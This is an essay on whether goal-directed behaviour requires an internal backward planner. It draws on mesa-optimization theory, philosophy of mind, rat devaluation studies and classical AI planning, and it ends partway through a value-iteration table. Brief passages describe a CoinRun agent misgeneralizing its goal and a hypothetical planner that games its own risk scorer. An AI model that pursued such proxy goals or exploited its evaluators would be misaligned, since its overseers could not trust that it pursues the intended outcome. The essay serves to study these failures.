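# Does Pursuing a Distant Goal Require an Internal Agent That Plans Backward from It?

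## The claim and its parts

Goal-directed behavior reaches the same outcome from many starting points and despite obstacles. People show it when they cross a city to catch a train even though their usual bus didn't come, and a chess program shows it by winning however the opponent plays. This definition covers only what a system does. AI researchers disagree about what has to happen inside the system, especially when the outcome is many steps away and the early steps look like detours. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) distinguishes between behavioral approaches, which estimate goal-directedness from a system's actions, and mechanistic approaches, which look for goals in its internal states.

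One natural view is that any system that reliably brings about a distant outcome must contain a unified inner part that represents the outcome, reasons back from it to the steps that lead there, and directs action accordingly. In 2019 the researcher Scott Garrabrant asked more generally whether agent-like behavior implies an agent-like architecture. A later dispute, over whether an AI system that can carry out long tasks must want things, partly overlaps with this question.

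### A key, a corridor and a door

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, works with a simulated corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, with a key at one end and a door at the other. An agent (the field's word for whatever does the acting, with no commitment about its insides) starts in cell 2 and can move left or right. It earns 1 point for reaching the door with the key and nothing for reaching it without, and every step costs a hundredth of a point. So the right opening move is to walk away from the door. (A near-twin of this corridor, in *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* (2026), adds separate actions for picking up the key and unlocking the door.)

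In *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value*, Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) extended the same problem over a longer period. Their agent can pick up a key in an opening phase that gives no reward. It then spends a long phase collecting apples, which are rewarded, before reaching a door that opens if it has the key. An observer who sees the agent fetch the key every time will be strongly inclined to conclude that it does so with the door as its goal.

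A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment. In Suau's corridor, a state is the agent's cell plus whether it holds the key, which gives fourteen states. An *action* is one of the available moves. A *policy* is a rule that maps what a system has observed to what it does next, however the rule is implemented, so a lookup table or a brain can be a policy. A *world model* is information inside a system that predicts what follows from each action in each situation, for instance that a step left from cell 3 leads to cell 2.

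An *instrumental action* is one taken because it helps bring about something else. Fetching the key is an example, since it earns nothing by itself. Here "because" can mean that the agent worked out that the key opens the door, or that some earlier process shaped the agent to fetch keys because they open doors.

Most of the systems at issue are *neural networks*, which are mathematical functions made of many simple connected units. Their behavior depends on adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure, rather than programmers, sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them toward values that score better on some measure. In *reinforcement learning*, the measure is reward. The system tries actions, some results earn points, and the procedure makes the actions that led to points more likely. The programmers therefore know what they rewarded and can watch the behavior, but they have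 to investigate to find out what rule the network learned.

A one-line policy moves the agent left when it lacks the key and right when it has it. From every cell, this gets the agent to the key and then to the door. The agent still reaches the door if it is moved back three cells on the way. The policy is therefore goal-directed by the behavioral definition, at least in a world of seven cells. Yet the rule doesn't represent an open door or predict the result of a step.

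In Suau's experiments, agents could follow different rules and still take the same route from their usual start. Starting from cell 2, a successful agent passes through cells 1 and 2 in both directions, so it has to check for the key in those cells. From cell 3 onward it always has the key, so it can choose its actions by location alone. Networks trained on raw action values (estimates of the total reward following an action) could learn to ignore the key in those later cells, and they did poorly when Suau started them next to the door without it. Networks trained on *advantages*, which measure how much better an action is than average given what the network takes into account, kept responding to the key and did well from both starts.

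The difference comes from which situations occur in training. Once a policy picks the best move 90 percent of the time, the agent holds the key on 99.9 percent of its visits to cell 6, so training rarely includes the case that would teach the network to check for the key. These tiny worlds were designed to expose this failure, and Suau draws no conclusions about larger ones. Still, the more robust networks need nothing more complex than the one-line rule.

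### Three claims in one

The planner view bundles together three claims that can come apart.

- The *representation claim*: the system has a goal representation, meaning that some state of the system, or of its input, stands for the outcome and helps to choose its actions.
- The *backward-reasoning claim*: the system derives its actions by starting at the goal and asking repeatedly what would have to come just before, until it reaches something it can do now. Programmers call this *backward chaining*.
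- The *unity claim*: one coherent sub-agent does both. A sub-agent is a distinguishable part of a system with its own goal representation and its own means of choosing actions for it.

The one-line rule succeeds without any of the three. Suau also imagines an office robot that fails because it lacks a representation of its goal. The robot has learned to fetch coffee and make copies. One day the direct corridor to the coffee machine is blocked, so it goes through the printer room and returns with a photocopy. It had learned to associate the printer room with making copies, so being there was enough to trigger copying.

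A system can represent a goal without reasoning backward from it. *Decision Transformer* (2021) describes a network that learns to predict the next action in recorded sequences, given the total reward remaining in each. To use it, an operator enters a high reward figure, and the network produces actions to match. That figure represents an outcome, though only coarsely ("success" rather than "door open"), and it helps determine what the network does. On a three-room version of the key-and-door task, the network produced near-optimal paths after training only on random walks.

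Nobody gave the network a step that starts at the door and works out what must come first. Only testing could show whether such a network learns one anyway, but the task gives no reason to assume so, because plain imitation of the successful walks also produced near-optimal paths in the same test. An ordinary route-finding program is a clearer example of a system that represents a goal and plans for it without reasoning backward. It can store "door open" as its target, simulate moves from its current cell, and stop when one sequence ends with the door open. This method is called *forward search*.

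Backward reasoning could also occur without unity. Suppose three small programs share a noticeboard that starts with the entry "open the door". The first program reads that entry and, if the agent has no key, posts "get the key". The second reads "get the key" and posts "go to cell 0". The third moves the agent toward whichever cell is posted. Together they work backward from opening the door to a step left, but none of them has both the final goal and the means to pursue it.

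In this toy example, it seems fair to call the three programs and the board together the planner. That description fits much less well if a fourth program starts posting "recharge the battery" on the board and sends the system the other way half the time. The system then still contains backward reasoning and goals, but it isn't much of a coherent agent.

### Four distinctions

Each of these claims is still ambiguous, and an argument for one reading often passes as an argument for another.

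The order of steps toward a goal can be worked out while a system is acting or while it is being built. Someone or something has to discover that the key comes first, but it need not be the thing that fetches the key. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses *optimizer* only for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is optimized to keep water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because a human designer did the search that found its shape.

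Chess endgame tables are a more striking case. To make one, a program starts from every checkmated position and works backward a move at a time, recording how far each position is from mate. This is about as pure as backward chaining gets, and it is all done before the game begins. A program playing from the table just looks up its move, even when mate is hundreds of moves away.

Something similar happened during learning in the experiment by Hung and colleagues. When the agent stood in front of the door, its memory system retrieved the earlier moment with the key, and the training algorithm added the value predicted at the door to the reward credited to that earlier moment. This reinforced fetching the key as though it had been rewarded immediately. The other networks in the comparison failed to fetch the key reliably. But when the apple rewards varied little, even a simpler network with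 no external memory learned the task, so the obstacle had been noise in the learning signal, not the lack of a planner. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* gives this contrast general names. A *direct* optimizer works out a solution to the case in front of it, while an *amortized* one applies a learned mapping from inputs to solutions.

The one-line rule serves only one goal, so it can't make the agent stop in cell 4 if someone wants that instead. An agent that pursues different goals on request needs a *goal-conditioned policy*, which takes a goal as an input and acts differently for different goals. The representation claim is true of such a system almost by definition, because the input already represents the outcome. We therefore can't infer much from it about systems that only ever pursue one goal.

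Variety in the environment is a separate factor that also matters. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a list of turns is enough to solve a single maze, whereas solving mazes in general takes a method for finding paths. They add that if the single maze is long enough, the list takes more space to write down than the method. A training process that favors short programs might then find the general method even if that maze is the only one used in training.

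**Part or whole.** Hubinger and colleagues use the term *mesa-optimizer* for a trained network that is itself an optimizer. The network as a whole runs the search, and they warn against reading the term as a "subagent" that has emerged inside it. Evidence that a network plans therefore does not show that it contains a planner that an investigator could pick out from the rest. The same distinction applies on a larger scale to the noticeboard, where the assembly pursues the open door but the program that moves the agent has only a cell number.

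**Necessary, or merely likely.** It might be possible in principle to reach distant goals without a planner and still be true that training nearly always produces one. Hubinger and colleagues sketch why it might. Suppose training has a fixed budget of optimization, $P$, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of policies still in the running. It has to prepare a network for $N$ situations, each of which calls for a completely different policy. Spending $f(x)$ of the budget buys a network that can do $x$ bits of searching for itself in whatever situation it meets. The remainder has to cover all $N$ situations, so each one receives

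$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

As an invented example, suppose $P$ is 1,000 and each bit of inner search takes 20 bits of training, so $f(x) = 20x$. With 10 situations, the total is $100 - x$, which is highest with no inner search. With 100 situations, the total is $10 + 0.8x$, which is highest when all of $P$ goes to inner search, at $x = 50$. The best choice switches at 20 situations, where $N$ equals the number of training bits needed for each bit of inner search.

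This is a toy model, as they acknowledge. It fails in the corridor, for example, where one line covers all fourteen states, so they do not need fourteen policies. Other pressures also disfavor inner search. A penalty on computing time favors working out answers beforehand, and a training process that improves a network by small steps can miss a good searcher if half-built searchers perform badly.

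These claims are about likelihood, but they are easily mistaken for claims about necessity. Nate Soares, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, writes that to imagine AI succeeding at long tasks without more want-like behavior is to imagine "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise". (Soares means wanting as observers see it from outside, and makes no claim about internal states.) Those are very different claims, since one working counterexample would refute the first, while the second can survive one or two. To test a claim of the second kind about inner planners, researchers have to examine the internals of trained systems and see how often they find one.

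## What it means for a system to represent a goal

Anyone who looks for a goal inside a trained network needs some idea of what would count as finding one. Philosophers have debated the same question about people and animals for decades, and an investigator would look in different places depending on which of two of their accounts she followed.

### A pattern outside or a state inside

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes a method of prediction he calls the *intentional stance*. The observer treats a thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett holds that having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way over a large range of behavior.

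This standard seems far too generous, as Dennett himself points out. A lectern never moves, so it could pass for a rational agent that wants to be at the center of the civilized world and believes it is already there. He excludes the lectern because this description doesn't help anyone predict what it will do, since everyone already knew it would stay put. A thermostat barely qualifies, because an engineer who knows the wiring doesn't need to talk about what it wants. Much the same is true of the one-line corridor rule (left without the key, right with it). Someone who has only watched the agent will predict it well by supposing that it wants to open the door, but someone who has read the rule can predict it just as well without that supposition.

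On Dennett's account, whether a system has a goal is still an objective matter. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics alone. They would miss something real if they didn't notice that countless other finger movements would have ordered the same 500 shares, with the same effect on the market.

Representational accounts are stricter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* describes a version in which believing or wanting something means standing in the right relation to an inner symbol with that meaning, and thinking is a series of such symbols causing one another. The philosopher Jerry Fodor was its best-known defender. On this view, a system has a goal only if it stands in the right relation to an inner symbol for that goal. A system could therefore lack the goal of opening doors even if treating it as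 a door-opener predicted its behavior perfectly.

In *Brainstorms*, Dennett (1978) used a chess program to answer Fodor. A programmer had criticized a rival's program to him by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But Dennett reports that nothing in the program amounted to the statement "I should get my queen out early".

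In Dennett's example, the programmer ascribed to the program an opinion about how to play, which is close to a want but not quite the same. Dennett also grants that the program contained many levels of explicit representation. The example shows one predictable tendency that nothing in the program explicitly represented, but it isn't evidence that a program could play good chess without representing checkmate anywhere.

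Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, objected that we should look for a program's goals in the representations that exist while it runs, not in its text. Suppose a chess program contains the rule "in circumstance C, make it a goal to bring out the highest-rated piece". If C usually arises early, when the queen is the highest-rated piece, the running program will form the goal "bring out the queen" in game after game. Someone who read only the code could easily miss this, because the rule doesn't mention the queen.

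Cummins finds that case boring and turns to cases where the program never forms such a goal. It might consider its pieces in order, from least to most valuable, and turn to the queen only when no other move scores well enough. If the scoring favors aggressive moves, which are scarce in the opening, the program turns to the queen too early. Or the program might have weak tactics for controlling the center, which good opponents exploit until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins remarks that the goal in that case is really the opponent's. Or the program might just execute an instruction to move the queen early without representing that instruction, much as a rubber band "follows" the rule of stretching when pulled.

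From the intentional stance, all these programs look alike until the situation changes. Against a beginner who never threatens the knights, the program with feeble tactics would probably keep its queen at home, while the one with the built-in instruction would bring it out as usual. *There's no observer-independent fact of the matter*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, includes the more general point that a description that has to hold up in new situations should match the causes of the behavior as closely as possible, which requires assumptions about the system's internal workings.

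A system can also represent a goal explicitly without behaving as that goal would suggest. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, imagine a hospital planner that prompts a language model (a network trained to continue text) for many possible operation plans. A second network estimates each plan's risk of a malpractice suit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. This system explicitly represents something like "avoid lawsuits" and uses it to choose plans. But given enough plans to choose from, Belrose and Pope expect it to settle on ones that exploit the second network's errors, such as having staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. An observer who expected clever and flexible lawsuit-avoidance because of the inner objective would predict the system's behavior badly.

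Dennett had no serious doubt that talk of beliefs and desires picks out real patterns in what people do. He treated whether a matching arrangement in the brain produces those patterns as a separate empirical question, and he guessed that some loose version of Fodor's answer would turn out to be right. So the two accounts disagree much more about what it takes to have a goal than about what an investigator would find in the brain.

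### Where a goal can be held

If some state does represent the outcome, it can be in any of several places, and its location affects how someone could find or change it.

The simplest place for a system to represent a goal is its current input. Decision Transformer, for example, receives its target reward as an input, so changing that number can immediately change its behavior without changing the network.

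A goal can also exist in a network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. The queen goal that Cummins's program forms in mid-game is the equivalent in ordinary software. Such a goal can arise halfway through a task and vanish at the end, so someone who reads only the input and the weights may miss it.

The weights stay fixed after training, so a goal held in them is the same in every run. This case is the hardest to interpret because a network that opens the door could work in either of two ways. Its weights may cause it to produce activity that represents the same goal each time, in which case there is a state to find. Or they may only embody a rule like the corridor agent's, in which case the open door was only part of the network's training history.

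An agent can also store a goal outside itself, by writing "get the key" in a file and reading it back later, much as the three small programs did with their noticeboard. Anyone who can edit the file can therefore change the goal.

A system can reliably reach a destination that isn't represented anywhere in it. Cummins imagines directions to his house that give only a few turns and a parked blue Chevrolet as a landmark. The directions usually work, but nobody could get his address from them without checking a detailed map or driving the route. If the neighbors park the car somewhere else, the directions may lead to the bus depot.

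### Four tests

Researchers can look for a goal representation in at least four ways, listed here from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

1. *Decoding*: an investigator can read the goal off the system's internal state.
2. *Disruption*: changing that state changes what the system does.
3. *Redirection*: changing that state makes the system pursue a different goal, and pursue it competently.
4. *Devaluation*: when the outcome loses its value, the system stops working for it, even before it has had a chance to learn by trial that the work no longer pays.

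Researchers can decode a goal by recording a network's activity while it pursues different goals, then training a small program called a *probe* to identify the goal from the activity. But the activity can contain information that the network doesn't use. Cummins describes a fault-finding program that checks the capacitors only after it has checked the power supply. While it is checking the capacitors, an observer can infer that the power supply is fine, although the program may not store that statement anywhere. Decoding also requires a network that has had more than one goal, because the probe learns from differences in activity between goals.

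Disrupting an internal state shows that the state matters somehow, but almost any damage to a working system changes what it does. If an agent stops fetching keys after someone scrambles part of its network, that part may have represented the goal, or it may have let the agent recognize keys.

Redirection is much harder to produce by accident, because random damage rarely sends an agent efficiently to a new destination. When redirection works, the system's existing abilities serve a new goal, which is called *retargeting*. A system doesn't have to plan to be retargeted, though. When someone turns a thermostat from 18 degrees to 21, the same machinery heats the room to 21.

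A system can also fail the redirection test while its behavior remains consistently directed at a goal, because its goal and skills may have become hard to separate as they developed. Belrose and Pope quote the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that fully separating the two is inefficient because the system would have to keep information that is useless for its current goal in case it is useful for another.

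To pass the devaluation test, a system must link an action to its outcome and the outcome to its current value. The thermostat has neither link, since 21 degrees can't lose its value for the thermostat while the dial is still set there. The four tests don't form a strict hierarchy, since an animal can pass the devaluation test while nobody knows which part of its brain holds the goal. But the devaluation test requires the most of the system and has the longest experimental record.

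### Rats and spoiled food

Animal psychologists needed the devaluation test because they had a similar dispute. According to Edward Thorndike's *law of effect*, a reward strengthens the link between a situation and whatever the animal did in it. On this theory, a trained rat presses a lever because it is in the box with the lever, and the food matters only because it once strengthened that link. Others, such as Edward Tolman, thought that rats press because they expect food. Both theories predict that the rat will press the lever as long as the food stays good.

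In 1981, the psychologists Adams and Dickinson distinguished between the theories by giving rats an aversion to a food. *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006) reports that the rats pressed a lever to earn 50 rewards at one per press and another 50 at an average of one per nine presses. As a control, the rats also received a different food regardless of what they did, according to *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011). Away from the lever training, the experimenters then paired one of the two foods with lithium chloride, which makes rats sick, so that the rats came to dislike that food. Finally, the experimenters gave the rats the lever again, but pressing it now produced nothing.

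Rats that had come to dislike the food they used to earn by pressing pressed significantly less than rats that had come to dislike the free food. Illness can't explain the difference, since both groups had been ill. And because no food arrived during the test, the rats couldn't have learned then that pressing led to food they now disliked. They must have already had the information that pressing brought that particular food, and combined it with their new dislike.

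Adams had reported the opposite result in 1980. After five sessions of training, four of them with a reward available only about once a minute, rats with an aversion to the food pressed as much as the others. So in 1982 Adams varied the amount of training. Rats earned either 100 or 500 rewards, always at one per press, and half of each group then learned to dislike the food. In the test without rewards, the averse rats in the 100-reward group pressed less than their controls, while those in the 500-reward group pressed about as much as their controls. To check whether the 500-reward group had acquired the aversion, Adams let presses produce food again, and the averse rats in both groups then pressed less.

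Cummins's distinction between novices and experts fits this rather well. A novice repairer knows that an unplugged appliance won't start and infers that the plug is worth checking, while an expert just checks it. They ordinarily do the same thing, but Cummins expects them to make different kinds of mistakes because only the novice works out what to do. A *cached value*, a stored number for how good an action is, would also keep a rat pressing, since the number stays high until new experience lowers it.

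The figures of 100 and 500 aren't general thresholds. In another of Adams's experiments, some rats earned only 100 rewards but received hundreds more for free, and their pressing was as insensitive to the aversion as that of rats that had earned all 500. This suggests that some of the apparent effect of practice came from exposure to the food. Colwill and Rescorla, using several actions and several foods, found that rats stayed sensitive despite long training. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes rats that could earn food only while a tone was sounding, and got some in only about half of the tones. An aversion to the food still reduced their pressing after about 1,054 rewarded presses, although about 360 can be enough to create a habit in the more usual procedure. Bouton's explanation is that an unpredictable reward keeps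 the animal attending to what it is doing.

Failing the devaluation test doesn't show that a rat has lost the information about the goal. Nelson reports that when Coutureau and Killcross inactivated a small region of the frontal cortex in overtrained rats, the rats became sensitive to the food's value again. It seems the link between pressing and food had survived the long training, but something had kept it from affecting behavior. Bouton's group got a similar recovery without surgery by moving rats to a different setting or giving them unexpected food. An overtrained rat might therefore pass a decoding test and fail the devaluation test for the same goal on the same day.

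The procedure is easy to apply to software. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* applies it to a simulated agent. The agent earns 1 point for pressing a lever and then visiting the food tray, and after training the food's value drops to minus 1. With software as with rats, experimenters must take care to convey the new value without letting the subject experience a press that leads to the bad food, because any ordinary learner would pass the test after that experience.

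### Trouble with the human version

By 2018, only one published experiment had found that long training affects people as it did Adams's rats, even though people obviously have habits. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, some for one day and some for three, then let each person eat one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The three-day group was less sensitive to this change than the one-day group and kept pressing the key for the unwanted snack.

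de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to get the effect and failed each time. Two of the five used Tricomi's own task. In another, 74 Cambridge students learned to press a foot pedal to avoid a mild shock to the left or right wrist. One group had 6 training trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the shock from one wrist, said so, and watched whether people still pressed the pedal for that side. The students with more training showed no stronger habit than the others.

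Perhaps an hour or a few days of practice can't override an adult's ability to follow a plain instruction. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite problem. If the devaluation is too weak, people keep working because they still want the reward, and the experimenter wrongly records a habit.

Klossek and colleagues had 42 preschool children touch pictures on a screen to start clips from two cartoons. After about ten clips from each, the experimenters showed one cartoon repeatedly until, presumably, it had lost its appeal. Children who had been free to choose between the two pictures during training now favored the picture for the other cartoon. Children who had seen only one picture at a time didn't, although they had started just as many clips of each kind. Ten clips of each cartoon is too little training to count as overtraining.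 Something about having a choice seems to help link an action to its particular outcome, and a system without that link will fail the devaluation test even if its behavior is newly learned.

Passing the test is therefore much more informative than failing it, because a pass is hard to explain unless the system connects the action with the outcome and the outcome with its current value. A system could fail because it acts from habit, because the devaluation was weak, or because one of those connections never formed.

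### Flies, black dots and a coin

Even if a system passes all four tests, people can still dispute which goal it represents. Fodor's example is a frog that snaps at flies. Where the frog lives, the small black dots in the air are quite often flies, so a frog that aims at black dots catches as many flies as one that aims at flies. Natural selection can't favor one over the other, because they leave the same number of offspring. Fodor took this as a serious objection to the theory of natural selection.

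Suppose an experimenter shows the frog a black dot that isn't a fly, and it snaps. We could say that it was after dots all along, or equally that it was after flies and made a mistake. Finding the brain state that drives the snapping, and even using it to steer the frog, wouldn't settle whether that state means "fly" or "dot".

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an AI agent that resembles the frog. The researchers trained it on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end. It still handled the obstacles well in the new levels, but it did not pursue the coin, which everyone had assumed was its goal.

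During training, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" predicted the same behavior, so an observer using the intentional stance could not choose between them. But the weights already determined what the agent would do if someone moved the coin, so there was a fact to discover, and the researchers discovered it by moving the coin. That result does not settle whether to call the agent's goal "the right-hand end", "the last wall" or just "rightward". Further experiments could distinguish some of these descriptions, for instance by using levels with the last wall on the left. Experiments may never distinguish others, because the network itself does not distinguish between them.

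Belrose and Pope report a reply to Fodor from the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, who says Fodor wrongly assumed that the frog has a perfectly precise goal which selection must somehow determine. He argues that nothing in the physical world has such goals. Real representations are fuzzy, and people arrive at them by abstracting from regularities in behavior. In his view, evolution never made flies rather than dots the frog's goal, so nobody has to explain how it could have.

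This seems right about the frog. If a frog responds to flies and dots in the same way under every condition, it's hard to see what would make one description of its goal true and the other false. Belrose and Pope apply the point to AI to argue against *goal realism*, the view that goals explain behavior and aren't just summaries of it. They argue that training only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. But the coin agent behaved well in every kind of level it met in training, then went wrong as soon as the coin moved. Their argument depends on which situations count as likely, and Rosenberg's answer doesn't help decide that.

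The rest of the CoinRun result is more favorable to their position. Placing the coin randomly in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to fix the problem. A vast number of strange policies would also have fit those mixed levels, but training still produced one that goes for the coin.

Dennett offers an explanation using the thermostat. The same device could just as well control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so there is little reason to say that its inner states are about heat. Suppose it also had an eye that could spot shivering people, an ear for complaints about the cold, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the same machinery could do, and Dennett thinks this makes it more reasonable to say that the device has beliefs about this room and its temperature. The meaning never becomes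 perfectly unique, even for people, but it becomes specific enough for every practical purpose. Levels with the coin in unusual places similarly narrow the goals that could be attributed to the CoinRun agent, since a policy that ignores the coin no longer earns the full reward.

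## Three ways a distant goal can guide the next action

In Suau's corridor, an agent has to fetch a key before going to the door. It could arrive at that order by reasoning back from the door, by imagining moves from its current cell until some sequence opens the door, or by comparing numbers it stored during earlier attempts. Programmers have built systems that work in each of these ways, and they know what happens inside because they wrote the code.

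### Backward from the goal

Aristotle describes the backward method in *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he writes that we deliberate about means, not ends. Doctors, for example, take the goal of healing as settled and ask what would bring it about, then what would bring that about, until they arrive at something they can do themselves. If several means would work, they look for the easiest and best one. If they come to something impossible, such as money they can't get, they give up. Aristotle compares this with the way a geometer analyzes a construction, where the last step of the analysis is the first step in carrying out the construction.

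He doesn't extend this account to everything that people and animals do. He thinks that children and animals act voluntarily, as do adults on the spur of the moment, but that only what someone decides by deliberating counts as choice.

In 1957 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed a program called the General Problem Solver, or GPS, which used *means-ends analysis*. This method finds a difference between the present situation and the goal, then picks an action that removes differences of that sort. If the action isn't possible yet, its requirements become new goals. Newell and Simon traced the method back to Aristotle. Spector's *Planning* repeats their example of a parent who wants to take a son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can change, but the car won't start without a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the parent first has to tell the shop that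 one is needed, and can do that by telephone.

The procedure takes little code. Norvig (1991), in *gps1.lisp*, built a version of GPS around a short function called "achieve". A goal counts as achieved if it already holds, or if the program can find and apply an action that produces it. Before applying an action, the function calls itself to achieve each thing that action requires. The program represents its goal and works backward from it, but calling a function this small an agent inside the program would be a stretch.

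For this to work, the program needs to know what each action requires and what it changes. The planner that Nilsson and Fikes described in *STRIPS* (1970) gave later researchers a standard format for that information. Each action has *preconditions*, which must be true before the action is possible, and *effects*, which are the facts it makes true or false. In Spector's example, eating macaroni, the preconditions are having macaroni and being hungry. The effects are that the macaroni is in the stomach and no longer on the plate, and the hunger is gone.

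*Classical Planning* (2010), a chapter of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, includes a problem about changing a flat tire. The flat is on the axle, a good spare is in the trunk, and the goal is to have the spare on the axle. The driver has four possible actions: move the spare from the trunk to the ground, take the flat off the axle, put the spare on the axle, or leave the car overnight in a bad neighborhood, where all the tires will disappear.

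*Goal regression* starts with a goal and an action that could be the last step toward it, and computes what must be true just before that action:

$$g' = (g - \text{ADD}(a)) \cup \text{PRECOND}(a)$$

Here $g$ is the list of conditions to satisfy, $\text{ADD}(a)$ is what action $a$ brings about, and $\text{PRECOND}(a)$ is what $a$ requires. The planner removes from the list what the action brings about, adds what the action requires, and repeats the process with the new list.

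| Action, working backward | What must be true just before it |
|---|---|
| (the goal) | The spare is on the axle |
| Put the spare on the axle | The spare is on the ground, and the flat is off the axle |
| Take the spare out of the trunk | The spare is in the trunk, and the flat is off the axle |
| Take the flat off the axle | The spare is in the trunk, and the flat is on the axle |

The bottom row describes the present situation, so the search stops there, and the actions from bottom to top are the plan.

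Leaving the car overnight would also get the flat off the axle, but the spare would disappear too, and the plan needs the spare at every stage. The chapter therefore counts an action as relevant only if it achieves something on the current list without undoing anything on it.

A planner that achieves its conditions one at a time has no such protection. In a well-known example, the Sussman anomaly, block C sits on block A, block B stands beside them, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. If the planner begins with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B, but then it has to take A off again to get B onto C. If it begins with "B on C", A ends up underneath both of the other blocks. The plan that works switches between the two conditions by moving C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B.

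*Problems with GPS*, a short list of the program's limits, includes this kind of undoing, which could send GPS into a loop. It also includes goals that give too little guidance. For example, knowing that the goal is checkmate isn't enough to work out how to play the opening.

### Forward from the present

The route-finding program uses forward search, which requires a world model to predict where each imagined action leads and a *goal test* to check whether an imagined state meets the goal. Forward search doesn't require working out what would come just before the goal.

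If there are 10 options at every step and the goal is 6 steps away, an unguided forward search may have to check $10^6$, or 1,000,000, sequences. *Bidirectional search* runs a second search backward from the goal and stops when the two meet. Each search covers 3 steps and about 1,000 sequences, so the total is roughly 2,000. With $b$ options per step and a goal $d$ steps away, the number of sequences falls from about $b^d$ to about $2b^{d/2}$. This assumes that there are about as many options per step backward as forward, and that the program can detect when the two searches reach the same state.

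Even that saving can be far too small. *Classical Planning* describes a problem with 10 airports, 50 planes and 200 packages, in which the goal is to move the 20 packages at one airport to another. Any person can see that the solution is to load all 20 onto one plane, fly it across and unload them. That takes 41 actions, and each state has, by the chapter's estimate, an average of about 2,000 possible actions. An unguided forward search therefore has about $2000^{41}$ sequences to consider, a number with 136 digits. For two searches that met halfway, the number would still have about 70 digits, if the backward search branched as much.

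Backward search works best when the goal narrows the options more than the present situation does. Someone who wants to buy a particular book online could choose among 10 billion ten-digit book numbers. A forward search would have to try purchases until one produced the right book. A backward search matches the book in the goal to the action of buying that book, and finishes in one step.

*Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studies a cleaner case, finding a path through a tree from its root to a goal at the end of some branch. A node can have many children but only one parent, so there is only one path back from the goal. The easy method is to trace that path to the root and then reverse it. A tree with 10 children per node and 6 levels of branching has 1,000,000 endpoints, but tracing back from any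 of them takes just 6 lookups.

Swapping the start and the goal reverses the advantage, making it easier to work forward. A leaf that falls into a mountain stream has only one route to the sea, because each stream flows into only one river. Someone searching upstream from the sea for the leaf's starting point would have to choose a branch wherever two rivers join.

In some problems, it is hard to take even one step backward. In one classic puzzle, the goal is to place queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. *Classical Planning* points out that there is no easy way to describe the boards that are one move away from a solution, whereas a forward search can add queens one at a time and check for attacks. Searching backward from checkmate is also hard because checkmate covers an enormous number of final positions, many of which have many possible predecessors.

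From about 1961 to 1998, researchers assumed that forward search was too inefficient to be practical. That changed when they found good *heuristics*, which are quick estimates of how far a state is from the goal. One way to get such an estimate is to assume that no action undoes anything. In the flat-tire problem, a planner using this heuristic would ignore the loss of the spare when the car is left overnight. The simplified problem is much easier to solve, and the length of its solution is a useful guide to the length of the real one. By 2010 most planners worked forward, even though backward search has fewer options per step in most domains. Backward search works with descriptions of whole sets of states, such as "the spare is on the ground, whatever else is true", and good heuristics for those are harder to find.

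So programs that everyone agrees are planners don't have to reason backward. A designer can build some backward reasoning into the heuristic, but the search doesn't depend on it.

### Values stored in advance

A heuristic estimates during planning how promising a state is. A system can also learn these estimates beforehand and store them as cached values. If the values are good enough, the system hardly needs to search.

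Take a corridor with states 0 to 5. The system can step left or right, it earns a reward of 1 on entering state 5, and the attempt ends there. To make sooner better than later, designers multiply future rewards by a *discount*, written $\gamma$, for each step of delay. Here $\gamma$ is 0.9. If $V(s)$ is the value of state $s$, and $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, then the best achievable values satisfy the *Bellman equation*:

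$$V(s) = \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma V(s') \right]$$

The value of a state is therefore the immediate reward $r$ for the best action plus the discounted value of the state that action leads to. The equation refers only to the next state, however far away the goal is.

A learner can start with every value at 0 and apply the equation to all the states in repeated sweeps:

| Sweeps completed | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
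|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.6561 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

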